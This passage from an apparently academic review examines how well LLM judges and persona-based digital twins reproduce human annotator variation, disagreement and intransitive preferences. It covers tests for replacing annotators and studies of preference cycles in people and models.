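Persona prompts are supposed to supply the personal differences that plain model judges lack. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, using unusually detailed personas. Each "digital twin" was a language model whose prompt contained about 128,000 characters of one real person's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. Across 19 new studies, the researchers put the same questions to 1,784 of the original respondents and to their twins.

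The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. They did not include pairwise comparisons of AI responses, so the results apply to preference labelling only by analogy. (Kirk and colleagues' role-played participants, who did judge chatbot responses, were also poor at reproducing individual judgments.)

The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant on 140. Peng and colleagues then measured how much the personal detail contributed. In the table, accuracy is one minus the average distance between a person's answer and the simulated one, as a fraction of the response scale. The correlation measures how well the simulated answers track differences between people on the same question.

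| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full history improved the correlation but hardly affected accuracy. Peng and colleagues explain this with two people of similar background who rate themselves 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Twins with only demographic information might both answer 3, while twins with the full history might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, but only the answers from the full-history twins are in the right order.

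A correlation of 0.197 is still low. In a linear fit, the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variance between people (the square of the correlation), and answers from the demographic prompts account for about 2%. The correlation without a persona is above zero because participants in some studies saw different versions of a question.

The twins may have varied so little because their answers stayed close to the model's default. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was on average 0.252 away from the real person's, but only 0.175 away from the answer of the same model with no persona. It was closer still, at 0.132, to the answer of a model given only the 14 demographic facts. The long history therefore moved the model only part of the way from its default answer, and largely in the same direction as a short demographic description would have.

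A higher temperature would widen the spread, but the extra variation would be unrelated to the person in the prompt. Peng and colleagues tried other temperatures and models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and got the best overall results from GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, with a correlation of 0.232.

Adding more twins does not solve the problem either, because they share the same bias. Their average answer differed from that of the people by 0.352 human standard deviations, an error that Peng and colleagues compare to the sampling error from asking only about ten people. The twins were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views, so a simulated panel would represent some minorities worst.

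### Asking a model how people will divide

A designer can ask a model what share of people would choose each answer, instead of simulating annotators one by one. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on hate speech, emotions in online posts, and preferences between chatbot responses from the HelpSteer2 dataset. Each item had several human labels, which gave an observed share p for one of the two answers.

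They used two metrics. Variance correlation measures whether the human variance, p(1 − p), and the variance implied by the model's prediction rise and fall together across items. The variance is highest at an even split and zero when everyone agrees. Distribution match is the average absolute difference between the predicted and observed shares, so lower is better.

Evaluating simulated disagreement requires comparing both the variance and the distribution of responses with those of people. If 80% of people choose A and the model predicts 20%, the variances are identical even though the model has the majority wrong. A model that predicts 50% for every item can score well on distribution match for items that divide people, but its predictions don't show which items those are.

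Ni and colleagues compared ordinary chat models, with and without instructions to reason step by step, with DeepSeek-R1 models, which were trained to reason on problems with checkable answers. The models had between 8 billion and 671 billion parameters. On items where between a third and a half of annotators were in the minority, the reasoning models matched the human distribution better than their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of paired comparisons, but asking the ordinary models to reason first improved their match in 70%. The poorer match therefore seems to come from the training rather than from reasoning itself. In 40 cases that the researchers read where the two kinds of model differed, the reasoning models' output usually treated all annotators as applying the guidelines in the same way, while the ordinary models' output took account of people's different backgrounds.

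None of the models did well on chatbot preferences. In a random sample of pairs, without worked examples in the prompt, the variance correlation averaged 0.14 for ordinary models, 0.18 for the same models with step-by-step reasoning, and 0.14 for the reasoning models. The best single model reached 0.23. Each pair had only a handful of human labels, so the observed shares were noisy, and even a perfect predictor would have scored below 1.

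On the contested chatbot pairs, the models on average predicted the human share less accurately than a constant guess of 50% would have. The average error was 0.27 for ordinary models, 0.20 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.24 for the reasoning models. Even the best model asked for a percentage had an average error of 0.18. By construction, the human share on these pairs was always between one third and two thirds, so a guess of 50% could never have been wrong by more than 0.17.

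Two small models fine-tuned on human labels had errors of only 0.09 and 0.11 on the contested pairs, but their variance correlations in the random sample were 0.00 and 0.02. They may have learned that people often disagree about these responses, but not which pairs cause disagreement. On hate speech and emotions, however, fine-tuned models usually beat the prompted ones on both metrics, so human labels were useful there.

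Ni and colleagues also compared two ways of using a model to estimate the share of people who would choose a label: asking it for a percentage, or sampling ten answers and counting them. Asking for a percentage gave the higher variance correlation in 95% of paired comparisons and the better distribution match on contested items in 98%. Sampling was better for predicting the majority label. The sampling prompt partly explains these results. It asked for the most likely human label, so a model that confidently predicted a 60% majority would give the same answer all ten times. Many simulated annotators get their noise by sampling in this way, and the frequencies they produce are a poor estimate of how people divide.

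### Judges read as probability distributions

A designer with access to the model's probabilities does not need to sample. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared two ways of using these probabilities. The usual method takes the judge's most probable answer, while the alternative takes the mean of all possible answers, weighted by their probabilities.

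Suppose a judge gives A a 60% chance of being better than B when A comes first and a 20% chance when A comes second. Taking the top answer each time gives one vote to each, a tie. Averaging the probabilities gives A a 40% chance, so B wins, because the judge favored B more strongly in the second order than it favored A in the first. In one test with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, averaging the probabilities over both orders before choosing the top answer raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%. Across all the settings tested, which included scores for single responses as well as pairwise comparisons, the mean was more accurate than the top answer in 92 of 120 cases.

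Step-by-step reasoning removes most of the information that the mean uses. When GPT-4o chose between two responses to MT-Bench questions, the standard deviation of its verdict averaged 0.114 without reasoning and 0.012 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Once the model has written an argument for one response, its final verdict is almost certain. The 0.012 measures the spread after a single piece of reasoning and excludes variation between different pieces of reasoning.

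The narrower distribution made GPT-4o slightly better at picking winners but worse at estimating how people's verdicts split. With two possible verdicts, reasoning raised its accuracy from 85.9% to 87.3% on MT-Bench comparisons where the human verdicts were unanimous. Across all comparisons, including those on which people disagreed, the mean squared difference between its prediction and the average human verdict rose from 0.101 to 0.136. A developer who selects a judge for its accuracy on unanimous pairs would choose the version with reasoning and miss this larger error.

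The spread of an LLM judge's probabilities carries some information about human disagreement. On 961 MT-Bench comparisons with more than one human verdict, the rank correlation between GPT-4o's spread and the spread of the human verdicts was 0.27 without reasoning and 0.19 with it. There was no correlation for Llama-3.1-8B. When GPT-4o rated single responses, the correlation was higher for correctness (0.36) and coherence (0.32), but its spread was unrelated to disagreement about complexity or verbosity.

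A correlation of 0.27 might help a developer decide which pairs to send to several human annotators, but it is too weak for the judge's probabilities to replace the annotators' answers. Using GPT-4o's full distribution instead of its top answer reduced the average distance from the human distribution only from 0.226 to 0.203, where 0 is a perfect match.

Position bias is one reason for the weak link. If a judge gives whichever response comes first a 95% chance of being preferred, averaging over both orders gives each response 50%. The judge then seems to predict an even split, even though people might be unanimous about that pair. On HelpSteer2's preference data, where Wang and colleagues found severe position bias, the spread of the judges' distributions did not correlate with human disagreement.

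### How tests for replacing annotators work

Choosing judges by their agreement with people favours judges with too little noise. In the 70/30 example from the first section, two people agreed 58% of the time, but a judge that always gave the majority answer agreed with a person 70% of the time. Formal tests of whether a model can replace an annotator have the same bias.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a test for datasets in which at least three people have labelled the same items. It has four steps:

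1. Set one person aside. For each item, find the share of the remaining people who agree with the judge and the share who agree with the absent person.
2. Count how often the judge's share is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the judge's. An equal score counts for both.
3. Test whether the judge's rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus a margin. The margin reflects the lower cost of the judge, and is 0.1 when the people are crowd workers and 0.2 when they are experts.
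4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for multiple tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

If three annotators each give the majority answer 70% of the time, a judge that always gives that answer agrees with two of them at least as well as the third does on 97% of items. The third annotator does at least as well as the judge on 85%. If the judge instead gives the majority answer on a random 70% of trials, as people do, both rates are 88%. With enough items both judges pass, but the one that always gives the majority answer scores higher. Calderon and colleagues prove more generally that, for labels chosen from a fixed set, the best possible judge always gives the annotators' majority vote.

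They tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench, the only one with pairwise comparisons between AI responses. The failure on MT-Bench is weak evidence against model judges, because the dataset had about two labels per item, which makes the test hard to pass, and the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* uses an equivalence test, which a model can fail by agreeing with people too much as well as too little. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level. The test replaces each person in turn with the model and compares alpha before and after, over many random resamples of the items. The model was equivalent to a person in rating films (p = 0.004),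 but the test could not establish equivalence on political fact-checking (p = 0.155). The second result means only that the data did not rule out a difference between the model and people.

Both tests need the same people to label every item, which is rare in preference datasets. AltRA-Test, which Omar and colleagues published in November 2026, does not. It compares an all-human panel with a mixed panel 300 times, each time on a new random sample of items with three human labels each. In each round, it subtracts the human panel's alpha from the mixed panel's and adds the permitted loss, which is a tenth of the human disagreement (1 − alpha). The judge passes if at least 95% of the results are above zero.

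In the 70/30 example, if A and B are each the majority answer on half the pairs, the human panel's alpha is 0.16. Adding the constant judge doubles it to 0.32. That gain exceeds the margin of 0.084, so the judge passes the standard test easily but fails the equivalence version. A judge that reproduced the 70/30 split would leave alpha at 0.16 and pass both tests with enough data.

Omar and colleagues ran the standard test on 18 models and 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations, and in 49 of those 71 the mixed panel agreed more than the human panel. Omar and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is a better choice than another annotator from the same pool. It could also mean that the model rarely gives minority answers, and we cannot tell from the agreement scores which explanation is right.

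The equivalence version does not guarantee realistic noise either. Suppose people are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the rest. Two people then agree 75% of the time. A judge that gives the unanimous answer where there is one, and a fixed answer to each of the other pairs, also agrees with a person 75% of the time, because either answer to an evenly split pair matches half the people. This judge passes the equivalence test, but a hundred labels per pair from it would show no disagreement, even on the pairs that split people evenly.

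This can happen because each panel contains only one label from the judge. The tests never compare the judge's labels with one another, so they do not measure within-annotator noise or disagreement within a simulated panel. They also do not detect position bias, cycles, context effects or drift. Omar and colleagues leave comparing the full distributions of human and model labels to future work.

They also advise against using AltRA-Test when alpha among people is below 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can pass when people hardly agree. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs, which include images, video and speech, fall below that level. MultiPref, which compares text responses, is above it at 0.28.

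### Disagreement as error and as information

Whether a judge should reproduce disagreement depends partly on what causes it. The best evidence for keeping only the signal that annotators share comes from Omar and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs whose correct labels are known. The average annotator was right 94% of the time. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate, eight passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. When there is a correct answer, most disagreement is error, and a judge that removes it improves the labels. Human annotators also get tired, misread guidelines and sometimes choose whichever answer maximises their pay. There is no reason to simulate any of that in a dataset meant to record what people want.

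The opposing view is that disagreement often shows that an item is ambiguous or that people have different values. Ni and colleagues cite several analyses that attribute most disagreement in language tasks to such systematic causes. Omar and colleagues' results on DICES-350, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, show that a majority label can conceal differences between groups. Four models passed the test when panels came from the whole pool of annotators, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. In simulations with a larger and a smaller group of annotators, a judge that followed the larger group's views also passed at high rates.

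Preferences between AI responses have no answer key like that of CIFAR-10H. Researchers can instead use the formula at the start of this section to distinguish noise from real disagreement, by having the same people judge the same pairs twice. A judge that always gives the majority answer mostly removes noise if people change their own answers as often as they disagree with each other, but it erases the views of a consistent minority if people nearly always give the same answer both times.

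The available figures suggest that noise could account for much of the disagreement. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed 32% of their preferences after three days, and the experts who labelled MT-Bench disagreed with each other 34% of the time when ties counted as a separate answer. But these were different people judging different pairs, so subtracting one rate from the other would not show how much of the disagreement is due to taste.

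## Intransitive choices in people and in model judges

Disagreement between annotators can also produce cycles in a dataset. The majority may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even though no individual has circular preferences. A cycle in the labels is therefore weak evidence that any annotator's preferences are intransitive, and comparing people with model judges requires knowing what causes the cycles in each.

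### Three sources of cycles

The simplest source is random error. Suppose an annotator ranks three responses in the order A, B, C but gives the wrong answer on any pair with probability e, independently of the other pairs. The answers form a cycle if only A against C goes wrong, which has probability e(1 − e)², or if the other two pairs go wrong and A against C does not, which has probability e²(1 − e). The sum simplifies to

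P(cycle) = e(1 − e).

An error rate of 10% produces cycles on 9% of triples, and an error rate of 25% produces them on 18.75%. Someone who flips a coin produces them on 25%, so the share of cyclic triples differs little between an annotator who is right three times out of four and one who guesses. AlpacaFarm, which flips a quarter of its simulated choices, will produce cycles on nearly a fifth of triples even where its annotators' underlying choices are consistently ordered. Repetition removes most of these cycles. If an annotator with a 25% error rate answers each pair eleven times and the majority answer counts, the error rate and the cycle rate both fall to about 3%.

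Collecting repeated votes does not remove a cycle that comes from pooling people with different rankings. The standard example is Condorcet's, from 1785. One annotator ranks the responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting gives a cycle however often they vote.

One person can produce the same pattern if their ranking varies. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a professor who always picks the nearer of two meeting places but teaches in a different building on each of three days. Over many weeks, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Her ranking on any given day contains no cycle.

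A person with fixed tastes can also have circular preferences. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes a reasonable-looking rule that has this result. For example, an annotator comparing AI responses might care most about accuracy, but ignore a difference of a single error and pick the shorter response instead. Suppose response A has three factual errors and 100 words, B has two errors and 200 words, and C has one error and 300 words. The annotator will always prefer A to B and B to C because of length, but C to A because C has two fewer errors.

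Tversky also proved that when people compare options attribute by attribute and add up the advantages, with three or more attributes, their choices are guaranteed to be transitive only if the weight they give a difference is proportional to its size. He expected people to compare this way more often when they see the options' attributes side by side, and to value each option as a whole when they see one at a time. A simulated annotator that gives each response a single score and then compares the scores cannot produce an intransitive cycle.

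Most preference datasets would not reveal cycles from any of these sources, because each response usually appears in only one comparison.

### What different kinds of noise allow

When choices vary, researchers define transitivity in terms of probabilities. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Under the same conditions, the strong form, which follows from the Bradley-Terry model, requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

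Tversky noted that the strong form holds whenever the chance of choosing A over B is an increasing function of the difference between their scores. This covers the Bradley-Terry model and the simplest version of Thurstone's model, in which every option has independent normal noise of the same size. The strong form can fail if the noise varies in size across options or is correlated between them.

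Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, gives an example of such a failure. Someone who cannot decide between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome chooses each half the time. They always choose Rome plus one dollar over Rome alone, but the dollar hardly affects their choice between Rome and Paris. The strong form of transitivity requires Rome plus a dollar to beat Paris every time. These preferences are not circular, so a failure of the strong form is not enough to show a cycle. The same failure could easily happen with AI responses if one is a copy of another with a typo corrected.

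A further condition, the triangle inequality, tests whether choices could come from a mixture of rankings. If 90% of rankings put A above B and 90% put B above C, at least 80% must do both, and all of those put A above C. In general,

P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) − P(A beats C) ≤ 1.

In Condorcet's example, the left-hand side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A group made up entirely of people with consistent rankings could therefore produce a cycle in which each option beats the next 60% of the time, but not 70%.

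| How choices vary | Weak form | Strong form | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per option, equal and independent noise | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| One score per option, unequal or correlated normal noise | Holds | Can fail | Holds |
| One ranking, same error rate (below 50%) on every pair | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| One ranking, error rates (below 50%) that differ between pairs | Holds | Can fail | Can fail |
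| A mixture of rankings, no errors | Can fail | Can fail | Holds |

All five rows describe people without circular preferences, yet each condition fails in at least one of them.

### Cycles in human choices between gambles

Tversky tested whether he could produce reliable cycles, not how common they are. He constructed five gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. He showed the prizes as numbers but the chances only as sectors of a disc, so that small differences in probability were easy to ignore. From 18 Harvard students, he selected the eight who, in a trial session, tended to choose the larger prize when the two gambles were neighbours and the better chance when they were the two extremes. Each then chose between every pair 20 times over five weeks.

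One student picked the larger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring options but in only 15% of choices between the two extreme options. Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by Tversky's test. In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Among the 15 of 36 students who passed a similar screening, 31% of triples were cyclic, compared with 20% expected from the best-fitting probabilities that satisfied weak stochastic transitivity. Afterwards, students were sure that their choices had been transitive, and some asked to see the records.

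The cycles depended on how Tversky spaced the gambles. When he doubled the steps in probability, the number of students who showed the screening pattern fell from 13 to 6 out of 36.

Later analyses overturned most of the result on gambles. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, wrote that the result remained controversial because Tversky's statistics did not allow each participant to have a different true ordering. His significance test also used a standard distribution that is wrong for hypotheses made up of inequalities. Iverson and Falmagne corrected this in 1985 and found only one significant violation of the weak form. Regenwetter and colleagues then tested the same data against the triangle inequality, which allows a student's ranking to change from one choice to the next. Six of the eight students violated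 it, but only one violation was statistically significant.

Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They used Tversky's gambles with prizes converted to 2007 dollars, a second set of cash gambles with equal expected values, and a third set with non-cash prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Each student chose 20 times between every pair in each set. Only one student violated the triangle inequality significantly, in both cash sets. Chance alone would produce two or three significant results in 54 tests at the 5% level. The test was reasonably sensitive, since it detected 77% of randomly generated violations in simulations.

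The same data show why counting cycles is misleading. The student with the significant violations had 29 cyclic triples out of 200 in one set and 46 in the other. Another student had 55 in one set, but a mixture of ordinary rankings fitted those choices well. The "intransitivity ratio" that *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (2025) proposes as a quality measure for rankings has the same problem.

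Very noisy choices can also be compatible with transitive preferences. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* (2022) applied the triangle inequality to 15 choices per pair from people with damage to a part of the brain involved in valuation, and found that their preferences were unstable but transitive.

Birnbaum objects that choice proportions cannot show whether a person's preferences are transitive. Suppose somebody has the single ranking X, Y, Z and errs on 10% of choices between X and Y, 10% between Y and Z, and 30% between X and Z. The left-hand side of the triangle inequality is then 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which exceeds the limit of 1 even though the preferences are transitive. Conversely, suppose a person prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X a third of the time, has the reverse of all three preferences another third, and ranks X, Y,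 Z in the remaining third. The person then chooses X over Y, Y over Z and X over Z two-thirds of the time each. These proportions pass both the weak test and the triangle inequality, although the person's preferences are circular two-thirds of the time.

He also rejects checking whether cycles in one direction outnumber those in the other, because errors can cause an imbalance. In the earlier calculation with e = 0.25, 14.1% of triples cycle in one direction and 4.7% in the other.

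Birnbaum's own method repeats each choice within a short session. It treats a reversal within the session as error, estimates a separate error rate for every pair, and allows true preferences to change between sessions. He tested it on gambles designed to produce intransitive choices. In one triple, X pays 15, 15 or 3 pounds with equal probability, Y always pays 10, and Z pays 27, 5 or 5, again with equal probability. X pays more than Y two-thirds of the time, Y pays more than Z two-thirds of the time, and Z pays more than X five-ninths of the time. A person who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Each of 22 participants answered every problem 60 times over 30 sessions. Most were consistent with transitivity, but seven had significant intransitive patterns at least part of the time.

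Response times provide another way to separate preference from noise, because people usually decide faster when their preference is stronger. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) shows when choices and response times together reveal which option a person really prefers, whatever form the noise takes, and applies the method to two existing datasets on gambles. Among the loops of options for which the data revealed every preference, 19% in one dataset and 14% in the other were truly intransitive. The most common pattern was the one Tversky had predicted, in which people accept a series of small trade-offs but reject their sum. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) had criticised the numerical index of intransitivity used in the study that produced one of the datasets, because it had no model of choice behind it, but the newer method does not depend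 on that index.

Some intransitivity thus remains after researchers model the noise, but only in a minority of people and option sets, and the clearest cases come from gambles designed to provoke it. We can't infer from these experiments how often annotators of AI responses have circular preferences. Two long answers differ in more attributes than two gambles, so annotators have more opportunity to shift their attention between attributes, but they rarely see answers that vary in the small, regular steps Tversky used.

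### Cycles in model judges

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles among three models' answers to the same instruction. The instructions came from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of a fixed baseline model. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged each pair twice in each order at temperature zero, and the researchers averaged the resulting probabilities.

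GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were cyclic on 4.0% of instructions when the three models it compared were far apart in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were cyclic on 21% to 23% regardless of which models it compared, close to the 25% expected from coin flips. An annotator with one true ranking and independent errors would match GPT-4-Turbo's rates by erring on 4% to 9% of comparisons, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's by erring on about 30% to 35%.

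Position bias caused many of these cycles. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences depended on the order of the answers. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed cycles even where none of them depended on the order, though much less often. Xu and colleagues suggest that a judge may compare answers of similar quality by different criteria in different pairs, as in rock-paper-scissors. That would match Tversky's mechanism, but they did not observe the criteria directly.

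Measures against position bias did not always reduce cycles. Asking the judge to reason step by step made it less sensitive to order but increased intransitivity. Allowing ties worsened both position bias and intransitivity. A checklist of criteria slightly reduced the number of cycles.

When GPT-4-Turbo judged 20 models, averaging its win rates over instructions removed every cycle in which one model beat a second, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first. Pooling can therefore hide cycles as well as create them, depending on whether the individual cycles run in the same direction. Smaller irregularities remained. As a contestant, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would beat Claude 3 Opus at the same rate, but it won 72% of the time. Differences of this size were enough to change rankings,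 and only a fifth of the models kept the same rank whichever model served as the baseline.

### People and model judges on the same questions

Both of those judges are now old, but Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested 13 newer models, including Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5-Chat, and applied the same measures to people. Their test suite, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each, or 15 pairs per question. Judges see every pair in both orders and may declare a tie. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, which is closer to reward modelling, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six.

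SAGE has two measures. The reversal rate is the share of pairs on which a judge's two verdicts conflict, including cases where it declares a tie in only one order. The violation score is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts on a question that would have to change for them all to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. For the human baseline, 20 graduate students judged 50 of the questions.

On hard questions, people's reversal rate was 0.332, between Gemini-2.5-Pro's 0.250 and GPT-5-Chat's 0.436. On easy questions it was 0.145, about the same as GPT-5-Chat's 0.143 and twice Gemini-2.5-Pro's 0.072. Violation scores on hard questions followed the same order, at 4.08 for Gemini-2.5-Pro, 6.52 for people and 6.70 for GPT-5-Chat. But the violation score mostly reflects the reversal rate, because no ranking can agree with two conflicting verdicts on the same pair. Every reversed pair therefore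 forces at least one change, and with 15 pairs per question, the violation score can't be lower than 15 times the reversal rate. Only the excess above this floor adds information about the consistency of the whole set.

| Judge (hard questions) | Reversal rate | Floor (15 × rate) | Violation score | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.332 | 4.98 | 6.52 | 1.54 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.250 | 3.75 | 4.08 | 0.33 |
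| GPT-5-Chat | 0.436 | 6.54 | 6.70 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.502 | 7.53 | 7.87 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.460 | 6.90 | 7.76 | 0.86 |

People had a larger excess than any of the 13 models, which ranged from 0.16 (GPT-5-Chat) to 0.86 (DeepSeek-V3.1). On easy questions the excess was close to zero, at 0.06 for people and 0.01 for both Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5-Chat.

An excess of zero means that some ranking fits every pair on which the judge was consistent and one of the two verdicts on every other pair. Reversing a consistent pair takes two changes, so the human excess is equivalent to reversing at most 0.77 of a pair per question, out of about ten consistent pairs. The corresponding figures are 0.16 out of about 11 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 0.08 out of about 8.5 for GPT-5-Chat.

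A judge can have a small excess without having a coherent ranking. A judge that always picks the first answer reverses every pair and has a violation score of exactly 15, so its excess is zero even though it has no preferences. Reversed pairs can hide cycles, because the calculation can use whichever of the two verdicts fits the ranking.

A judge that flipped a coin for each of the 30 verdicts would reverse half of its pairs. The other half would contain a cycle on 46% of questions, which gives an average excess of at least 0.92. GPT-4o-mini also reversed half its pairs, but its excess was only 0.34, so its reversals were not independent coin flips on every pair. Position bias would explain this, as would switches between a tie and a preference.

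The human figures have a different problem, because Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different annotators so that no one could repeat an answer from memory. A human reversal can therefore be a disagreement between two people who are each consistent. The human reversal rate of 33% is close to the 34% at which AlpacaFarm's human annotators disagreed with one another. Each model, in contrast, judged both orders itself. Feng and colleagues conclude that qualified people struggle to keep their preferences stable and transitive, but the experiment measured the consistency of a group. A like-for-like comparison would give the two orders to two different models, or to the same person some time apart.

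Pooling also affects the human excess, because the verdicts on one question came from several people and could form a Condorcet cycle. Random error may also account for much of the excess. Ignoring ties, suppose the annotators shared one ranking per question and every verdict had the same chance of being wrong. A reversal rate of 0.332 would then imply an error rate of 21%. Correcting every error would restore the ranking, so the violation score could average at most 30 × 0.21, or 6.3. The human score of 6.52 is slightly higher, but it comes from only 50 questions. If people instead guessed on two-thirds of the pairs and made no errors on the rest, the reversal rate would be the same and the limit would rise to about 10. The human excess is therefore compatible with noise, disagreement and real intransitivity, and SAGE's two scores cannot distinguish them.

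Testing individual annotators would take a long time. The graduate students averaged 10.4 minutes per comparison of hard answers. If one of them judged just three pairs 20 times each, the number of repetitions Tversky used, a single question would take more than ten hours.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether models change their criteria from pair to pair. They had a model write one set of criteria for each question and apply it to every pair. The reversal rate fell by 16.1% and the violation score by 11.0%. They take this as evidence that shifting criteria had caused much of the inconsistency. But the floor must fall by the same 16.1% as the reversal rate, so the excess above it grew. For example, a floor of 6.0 and a score of 6.3 would fall to about 5.0 and 5.6. Fixed criteria made verdicts on single pairs more stable but did not make the remaining verdicts fit one ranking better. This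 may be because some pairs stopped reversing, which exposed cycles that the reversals had hidden.

Pooling model judges had mixed effects. A panel of three stronger models had a slightly lower reversal rate than its best member, and the excess fell from 0.33 to 0.22. A panel of three weaker models also had a lower reversal rate than its best member, but the excess rose from 0.35 to 0.45. Condorcet's example shows how the excess can rise, since a panel's combined ranking can be inconsistent even when each member's ranking is consistent.

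### Several rankings within one model

A single model may also behave like a group of people with different rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this with seven open-weight models on four tasks. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life, or which person a runaway car should hit. The last task used characters from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected many people's answers to such dilemmas. Each task had 50 items, and the models repeatedly judged all 1,225 pairs, in both orders and with four prompt wordings.

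Chawla and colleagues' test measures how far choices fall short of the strong form of transitivity. It first ranks the items by their average win rate. For every triple, it then calculates how far the top item's win rate over the bottom item falls below the larger of the other two rates, and it averages these shortfalls. Noise creates some shortfall even in a judge with perfectly ordered preferences. To account for this, the researchers fitted a curve in which the chance of winning depends only on the gap between two items' average win rates. They then simulated 1,000 datasets from the curve and compared the simulated shortfalls with the one in the real data.

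Almost every model on every task had a larger shortfall than this noise could explain, even within a single prompt wording and presentation order. The difference varied greatly. It was 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, which is negligible in practice, and 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. Some triples were outright cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

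Chawla and colleagues state that every random utility model, in which a choice depends on each item's score plus noise, satisfies the strong form. That is true only if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item. The Paris and Rome example fails the strong form without any cycle, and some of the model judges' failures could arise in the same way. Failing the test therefore rules out the Bradley-Terry model and its close relatives but does not prove that the judges' preferences are circular. Chawla and colleagues did not report the test for people, so it can't be used to compare human and model intransitivity.

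To explain the shortfalls, they fitted a mixture of rankings. Before each choice, the judge draws one of up to five sets of scores, and set k has probability πk. With probability αk it then guesses, and otherwise it follows the Bradley-Terry formula with that set's scores:

P(A beats B) = Σk πk · [αk/2 + (1 − αk) / (1 + exp(−(sA,k − sB,k)))].

This extends the idea behind the triangle inequality by adding errors to the mixture. The effective number of orderings is the exponential of the entropy of the weights, exp(−Σk πk ln πk). It equals 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 5 if five orderings share it equally. In the pooled human choices on the Moral Machine, three orderings had weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, so the effective number was about 2.6.

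| Judge | Moral Machine | City populations |
|---|---|---|
| People (pooled) | 2.57 | Not tested |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.11 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 |

On the Moral Machine, some models are above the human figure and others are below it, but the human and model figures reflect different kinds of variation. The human data combine choices from many people, so the orderings may belong to different groups, each with a stable view. A model's orderings come from repeated answers by one system, which is more like one person changing their ranking from one occasion to the next than like a population whose members disagree.

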